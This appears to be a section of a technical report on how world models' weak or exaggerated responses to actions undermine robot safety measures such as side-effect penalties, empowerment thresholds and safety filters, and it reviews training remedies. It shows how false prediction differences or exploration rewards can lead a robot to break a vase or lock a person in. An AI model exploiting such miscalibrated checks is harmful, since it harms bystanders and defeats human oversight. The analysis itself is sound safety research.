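The measure has to require passing the tests in both columns, because a model that ignores actions can pass every test in the last column and one that overreacts to them can pass every test in the middle column.

Before running these tests, the tester should confirm that the model receives actions in the form it was trained on and that its observations show the harm. The tester should base the pass mark on the safety measure that will use the model. In the earlier AUP example, a model with a response fraction of 0.5 just passes and one with 0.1 fails.

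The choice of states matters as much as the choice of actions. Recordings mostly contain states where nothing goes wrong, so the tester should add states where the safety measure has to work, such as the robot standing next to the vase. The tester should also count each failure individually, because an average can hide it. If a model ignores actions in one room out of 100, a check of ten random rooms will miss that room 90% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of states fail, the tester must test about 300 random states and find no failures.

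If a safety measure limits how much control a person can lose, the tester also has to vary the person's actions, since a model can follow the robot's commands and ignore the person's actions. Where no simulator exists, engineers could stage the harm with cheap objects, such as plastic cups in place of vases, but this would miss harms nobody thought to stage. None of these tests can settle the same-episode questions that *WhatIf* raises.

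## Can training or design restore the missing comparison?

Developers can make a world model respond more to actions by changing its data, latent state or training loss, and some of these changes have greatly improved planning. But a stronger response isn't always more accurate, and the training loss can measure that accuracy only if the data include the effects of other actions. Developers can also design the safety measure to rely less on the model.

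### Collecting data in which actions vary

Random actions are the simplest source of variety, but how well they work depends on the setting. Bateman and colleagues found that in Four Rooms, a small gridworld, uniformly random actions gave the best models when episodes began in random places but did much worse when the starting place was fixed. In Push-T, adding random episodes to expert ones brought no lasting improvement in predictions of the pusher's position.

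Their own method, *Action Influence Maximization* (AIM), looks for transitions that the data lack. It trains a policy to collect them, using the reward

r = log q(a | s, s′) − log β(a | s) + log ρ(s) − log d(s)

Here q is the estimated probability of the action given what followed, β is the action's probability in the data so far, d is how often a state appears in the data, and ρ is how often the model will need to predict from that state. The first two terms are high when an action is rare but easy to identify from its outcome. The last two steer the policy toward states that are underrepresented in the data relative to how often the model will need to predict from them. After each batch of 100 episodes, the system re-estimates the reward and repeats the process.

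The table extends the earlier Push-T results. Each score is the share of an object's true position that the predicted images recovered. The weak policy is a poor imitation of the expert, and the push-away policy moves the block to unusual places.

| Training data | Pusher, weak policy | Block, weak policy | Block, push-away policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 expert episodes | 0.267 | 0.322 | 0.190 |
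| The same, plus 500 recoveries from mistakes | 0.272 | 0.378 | 0.216 |
| The same, plus 500 that seek hard-to-predict transitions | 0.222 | 0.393 | 0.242 |
| The same, plus 500 from AIM | 0.485 | 0.403 | 0.201 |
| 300,000 expert episodes | 0.275 | 0.400 | 0.282 |

AIM improved predictions of the pusher by far the most. A side-effect penalty depends more on predictions of the block, because the block, like a vase, is an object the robot may hit. When the policy pushed the block to unusual places, AIM's improvement was within the margin of error, and two of the other datasets did clearly better. All of these tests were in simulation.

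### The danger of trying harmful actions

In the vase room, AIM would lead the robot to break more vases. A broken vase shows that the robot took the short cut, so q is 1 and the first two terms of the reward come to −log₂ 0.02, or 5.64 bits, compared with 0.03 bits for waiting. The other two terms are the same for both actions. In the paper's idealised update, the new policy is proportional to the old one multiplied by e^r, with r in natural logarithms. This makes the two actions equally likely, so a robot that took the short cut on 2% of steps would now take it on half.

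Exploring untried actions is harmless in a simulator, but on real hardware it could spill chemicals or injure a bystander. A safety filter can't easily prevent this, because it would need to know which untried actions are harmful, and the data don't show that yet.

Small random changes to safe actions carry less risk, but the model also learns less about rare harms from them. Suppose an arm passes 10 cm from the vase, and random noise shifts its path with a standard deviation of 2 cm. The arm will reach the vase about 3 times in 10 million passes, so the model will almost never see an example of the harm. Engineers can instead produce the harm in a simulator or with cheap objects such as plastic cups. If the effect is as predictable as a vase falling, a few examples may be enough, but the model still has to apply what it learned from plastic cups to glass.

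*Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* describes a way to choose small changes to actions instead of drawing them at random. The method moves the recorded action one step in the direction that most reduces the model's prediction error for the recorded future. A simulator then runs the new action from the same state and adds the true outcome to the data. In tests on two tasks, starting with 5% of the original data, this led to better planning than random changes of the same size. The method can't start from a model that is fully insensitive to actions, because that model's error is the same for every action and no direction reduces it.

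### Making the action recoverable

Another remedy requires the latent state to keep enough information to identify the action. Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026), in *Sensorimotor World Models*, add an inverse model h to a joint-embedding model and train everything together on

loss = ‖ẑ′ − z′‖² + λ‖h(z, z′) − a‖²

where z and z′ are the encodings of two successive observations and ẑ′ is the model's prediction of the second. An encoder that gave every image the same latent state would make the first term zero, but the second term would be large because h could do no better than guess the average action.

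On a simulated task with a robot arm and a cube, planning with this loss succeeded 84% of the time. A model with the same encoder and predictor but a different safeguard against collapse succeeded 59% of the time. The two were about equal on three simpler tasks.

The loss also removes information. In a toy world with one dot that the agent controlled and another that moved at random, the encoder ignored the second dot. That helps when the dot represents traffic or weather. But in Push-T, the model also kept less information about the angle of the block. A small network that estimated this angle from the latent state explained 88% of its variation, against 99% for the comparison model. As with the inverse-model probe, the pusher's own movement is probably enough to identify the command, so the loss does little to make the encoder precisely record the block or other objects, such as a vase.

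Ivashkov and colleagues consider this loss of information an advantage. They may be right about planning, but a side-effect penalty is supposed to protect things unrelated to the task.

*Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* tested a similar loss on Push-T recordings that used 24 different visual styles. Planning success rose from 9.1% to 77.2%. With only one style it rose from 72.2% to 87.5%, so the loss helped more when irrelevant visual differences were large. Success was only 9.4% when the researchers shuffled the action labels and 21.1% when they stopped the inverse loss from changing the encoder, which supports the explanation that the encoder learned from the actions. The gain mostly disappeared on visual styles not in the training data, where success was 13.4% with the loss and 4.2% without it.

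In both methods, the inverse loss trains the encoder, not the predictor. The latent state may then record whether the vase is broken, but if only 2% of the data show the short cut, using the action still does little to reduce the predictor's loss.

### Recovering the action from the prediction

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AD-WM*, apply the inverse loss to the predicted state as well, which trains the predictor directly. Their model also predicts the change in the latent state and adds it to the current state, so it doesn't have to reproduce everything that stays the same. They tested planning on the cube task from difficult starting positions, where the gripper was not touching the cube:

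| Model | Planning success |
|---|---|
| LeWM, the baseline | 3.7% |
| Action recovery only | 14.4% |
| Predicting the change only | 34.7% |
| Both (AD-WM) | 52.0% |

Predicting the change brought the larger gain, although it doesn't by itself require the model to use the action. AD-WM had the highest prediction error of the five versions whose error the paper reports, 57% above the baseline's. Latent errors in different models are not on the same scale, but a developer who chose the model with the lowest error would have picked the one that planned worst.

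On a real robot arm, basic pick-and-place success rose from 19 of 45 trials to 32 of 45. The team tested the two models in separate blocks instead of in random order and supplied pictures of the intermediate goals by hand.

### Training on the effects themselves

A loss can also compare the predicted effect of an action with its true effect. The WorldEcho team, Chen and colleagues, do this in WorldSync with pairs of simulated runs that start from the same observation and use different actions. If x_A and x_B are the true future videos, in compressed form, and x̂_A and x̂_B are the model's estimates of them, the loss amounts to

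‖(x̂_A − x̂_B) − (x_A − x_B)‖²

The model makes both estimates from the same random noise, so the noise doesn't contribute to the difference between them. During training, a small extra network also uses the model's internal features to predict how the grippers will move.

An experiment on ten tasks separated the contributions of data and loss:

| Training | Gripper path error |
|---|---|
| Expert actions only | 0.0314 |
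| Wider mix of actions | 0.0204 |
| Wider mix and effect loss | 0.0176 |
| Wider mix, effect loss and gripper network | 0.0138 |

The wider data cut the error by 35%, and the two additions cut the remaining error by 32%. But on the full benchmark, Cosmos-Predict2.5 trained on the wider data without either addition had a lower path error than WorldSync (0.0127 against 0.0176). The path errors cover only the grippers, although the effect loss also applies to objects.

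Such pairs are hard to collect on real robots. *Learning What Actions Change* (2026) avoids the need for pairs by adding random noise to a robot's actions and logging it. Its training loss, AFFECT, measures how features of the video vary with the noise:

loss = Σ_ij (average of g_i × [φ_j(real video) − φ_j(generated video)] / s_ij)²

Here g_i is a feature of the noise, adjusted to average zero, φ_j is a feature of the video, and s_ij puts the terms on a common scale. Suppose one unit of noise moves a cup by β in reality and by β̂ in the model. The corresponding loss term is then proportional to (β − β̂)². It is zero only if the model's response has the right size and direction, so it penalises an exaggerated response as well as a weak one.

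The paper tested AFFECT by comparing success rates inside the model with success rates on the real robot. On one robot arm, the correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.79, and it also rose in the five other combinations of model and robot. The comparison models used the same noisy data, so the gain came from the loss function. In simulated pick-and-place tasks, a planner succeeded 47% of the time when it chose at random among candidate actions, 60% when it used the ordinary model and 68% when it used the model trained with AFFECT.

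AFFECT matches the average response over all scenes, so a model that doubles the effect in half of them and ignores it in the rest gets the same score on that term as a perfect model. A side-effect penalty computed with that model would be too strict in the first half and absent in the second. The noise must also be large enough to cause the harm occasionally, which brings back the problem of the arm that passes 10 cm from the vase.

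### Learning only the difference between actions

*Counterfactual quotient models*, from a different Chen and colleagues at Beihang University, don't predict the future at all. They predict only how the future after each action differs from the average over actions:

κ(s, a) = F(s, a) − Σ_b ρ(b | s) F(s, b)

F is the predicted future, and ρ gives each action its weight in the average. If waiting and the shortcut have equal weight, the chance of breakage has a κ of −0.5 for waiting and 0.5 for the shortcut. Subtracting the first value from the second gives 1, the true difference.

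To train the model, the researchers copy a simulator's state, try a different first action in each copy, and keep the later actions and random events the same across copies. Leaves outside the window then move identically in every copy, so they cancel when the copies are compared. If the copies had independent random events, a background with a variance of 100 would add 200 to the variance of every measured difference.

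In the tests, the model had to pick the best first action for rewards it had not trained on. The effect error is the squared error in κ divided by the size of the true κ, so a model that predicts no difference scores 1.

| Simulated task | Quotient model correct | Ordinary world model correct | Chance | Effect error of quotient model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 99.98% | 25% | 33% | 0.000007 |
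| Reacher | 95.5% | 26.0% | 20% | 0.04 |
| Cheetah | 64% | 27% | 20% | 0.45 |
| Walker | 31% | 30% | 20% | 1.05 |

On Walker, the most complex of the four, the model's estimates of the differences were slightly worse than predicting no difference. The researchers suggest that its eight-number internal code was too small.

A quotient model seems well suited to AUP, which uses only differences, but AUP assumes that the agent acts as well as possible after the first action, while this model assumes a fixed policy. AUP may also divide by the total value of doing nothing, which a quotient model doesn't provide. The model is a poor fit for a safety filter because all the differences are zero both when every action breaks the vase and when every action is safe.

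### Can a loss create differences that don't exist?

The main objection to these methods is that a loss may reward different predictions for different actions even when the true outcomes are the same. ActSWM's hinge loss, for example, penalises similar predicted futures whether or not the actions lead to similar outcomes.

A small example shows how action recovery can do this too. Suppose the vase is already broken, so two actions coded as +1 and −1 both lead to a true latent state of 0. The model predicts +d after one and −d after the other, and a fixed decoder estimates the action as L times the prediction. The total loss is

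d² + λ(1 − Ld)²

which is lowest at d = λL/(1 + λL²). With L at 1 and λ at 0.1, d is 0.09, so the model predicts a difference where there is none. If the true outcomes were +0.1 and −0.1, the same loss would almost double them to 0.18. If they were +1 and −1, it would leave them unchanged. The error is therefore worst for actions with little or no effect. A more sensitive decoder needs a smaller false difference. With L at 100, d is only 0.01.

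Recovering the action from real observations is safer, since an encoder can't give two identical images different latent states. The encoder can still exaggerate a small visible difference, such as the position of the robot's hand. Ivashkov and colleagues add that it may keep features that tend to accompany an action in the recordings, even if the agent doesn't control them.

| Training method | When two actions have the same true outcome | Data it needs |
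|---|---|---|
| ActSWM's hinge loss | Penalises similar predictions | Ordinary recordings |
| Action recovery from predictions | Rewards a difference | Ordinary recordings |
| Action recovery from observations | Can exaggerate small visible differences | Ordinary recordings |
| Action-consequence alignment | Accepts equal predictions | Ordinary recordings |
| AFFECT | Pushes the average response towards zero | Recordings with logged noise |
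| WorldSync's effect loss and quotient models | Push the difference towards zero | Runs of several actions from one state |

*Action-consequence alignment* penalises the model when a nearby action explains the recorded future better than the recorded action does. This improved planning modestly on all the tasks tested. It doesn't penalise ties, so it doesn't reward false differences, but a model that ignores actions entirely produces only ties and gets no penalty.

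The methods that check the size of the response all need data about other actions. Ordinary recordings lack this data if the expert never varied the action. Radha and Goktas both avoided this problem by restarting a simulator with newly sampled actions.

None of these studies appears to report how far apart a model's predictions are when the true outcomes are identical. As a related control, *Learning What Actions Change* trained a model to match randomly shuffled noise. The generated videos were clearly worse than with no extra loss, so at least in that model, training for the wrong response visibly reduced video quality.

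### From false alarms to broken vases

A side-effect penalty based on false differences would discourage harmless actions. Suppose that moving a cushion gives the robot a reward of 0.04 and does no harm, but false differences in the model's predictions produce a scaled AUP penalty of 0.1. With the penalty weight at 1, the robot leaves the cushion alone.

The operator may then lower the weight to just below 0.4, where the robot becomes useful again. But the shortcut earns 0.5, and its correct penalty of 1 now subtracts less than 0.4, so the robot breaks the vase even though its model predicts the breakage perfectly.

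False differences between predicted outcomes can hide a harm when a safety rule relies on empowerment. If a person is locked in a room, trying the door and sitting still both leave them inside. A model that predicts slightly different futures for the two, with no randomness, gives the person 1 bit of empowerment, because empowerment depends on whether outcomes can be told apart, not on how much they differ. A rule that requires at least 0.5 bits would then let the robot lock the door. A model that ignored the person's actions would give 0 bits, so the same rule would stop the robot.

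### Asking less of the model

A designer can also build the safety measure so that the model's weak response to actions does less damage, for example by using observations instead of predictions wherever possible. In a room where nothing else moves, the robot can pause and watch, and what it sees is a good estimate of what would happen if it did nothing. The model then has to predict only the result of the action. This doesn't work if people are walking about, and the robot can't wait to observe the result of the action, because by then it may have broken a vase.

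Known physics can supply part of the response. Suppose a geometric calculation accounts for a share k of an action's true effect, and a learned model with response fraction b predicts the rest. The combined response is

k + b(1 − k)

With k at 0.8 and b at 0.1, the response is 0.82, well above the 0.495 needed for the robot in the AUP example to leave the vase alone. Even if the learned part fails completely, the response is still 0.8.

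Designers can also specify some effects by hand, for example by treating any contact with a glass object as a breakage. The measure then uses the larger of the model's and the rule's estimates of the harm. This protects the vase even when the model is insensitive to the robot's actions, but it causes false alarms when the robot touches a glass gently. It also loses some of the advantage of side-effect penalties, which is that nobody has to list every possible harm in advance.

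Finally, the robot can stop relying on the measure where the model fails a probe. Engineers could run the tests described earlier and approve the measure only for the kinds of situation in which the model passes. Checking during operation is harder, because a response of zero is correct when the vase is already broken. The robot can again check the model against the geometry. If the planned path runs through an intact vase and the model predicts no change to it, the robot should stop and ask a person. Where stopping is dangerous, as in a moving car, the designer needs a fallback that doesn't depend on the same model.

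### Tested for safety, or only for planning?

| Remedy | What researchers have tested it for |
|---|---|
| AIM | Accuracy of predicted images |
| Action recovery | Planning |
| WorldSync | Following commands and training robot policies |
| AFFECT | Evaluating robot policies and planning |
| Quotient models | Choosing actions for new rewards |
| Observed outcomes with an exact baseline | Side-effect penalties in gridworlds |
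| Fixed geometric check | Safety filter for simulated robots |
| Stopping when a reference action has no predicted effect | Proposed for side-effect penalties |

Among the results for the training methods, the AD-WM robot trials come closest to a safety test. When the robot had to put a doll in a basket, it made uncontrolled or implausible movements in 2 of 10 trials, compared with 6 of 10 with the comparison model.

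A world model's success at planning is weak evidence that it will support a safety measure. A planner can tolerate errors in ranking the rest of the plans as long as it finds a good one, but a side-effect penalty has to be right about the harmful ones. Qiu and colleagues had each model rank 300 candidate plans and compared the ranking with the true outcomes. AD-WM's shortlist of 30 usually contained a plan close to the best. Over all 300 plans, though, its ranking correlated with the true outcomes no better than the baseline's did (0.448 against 0.460).
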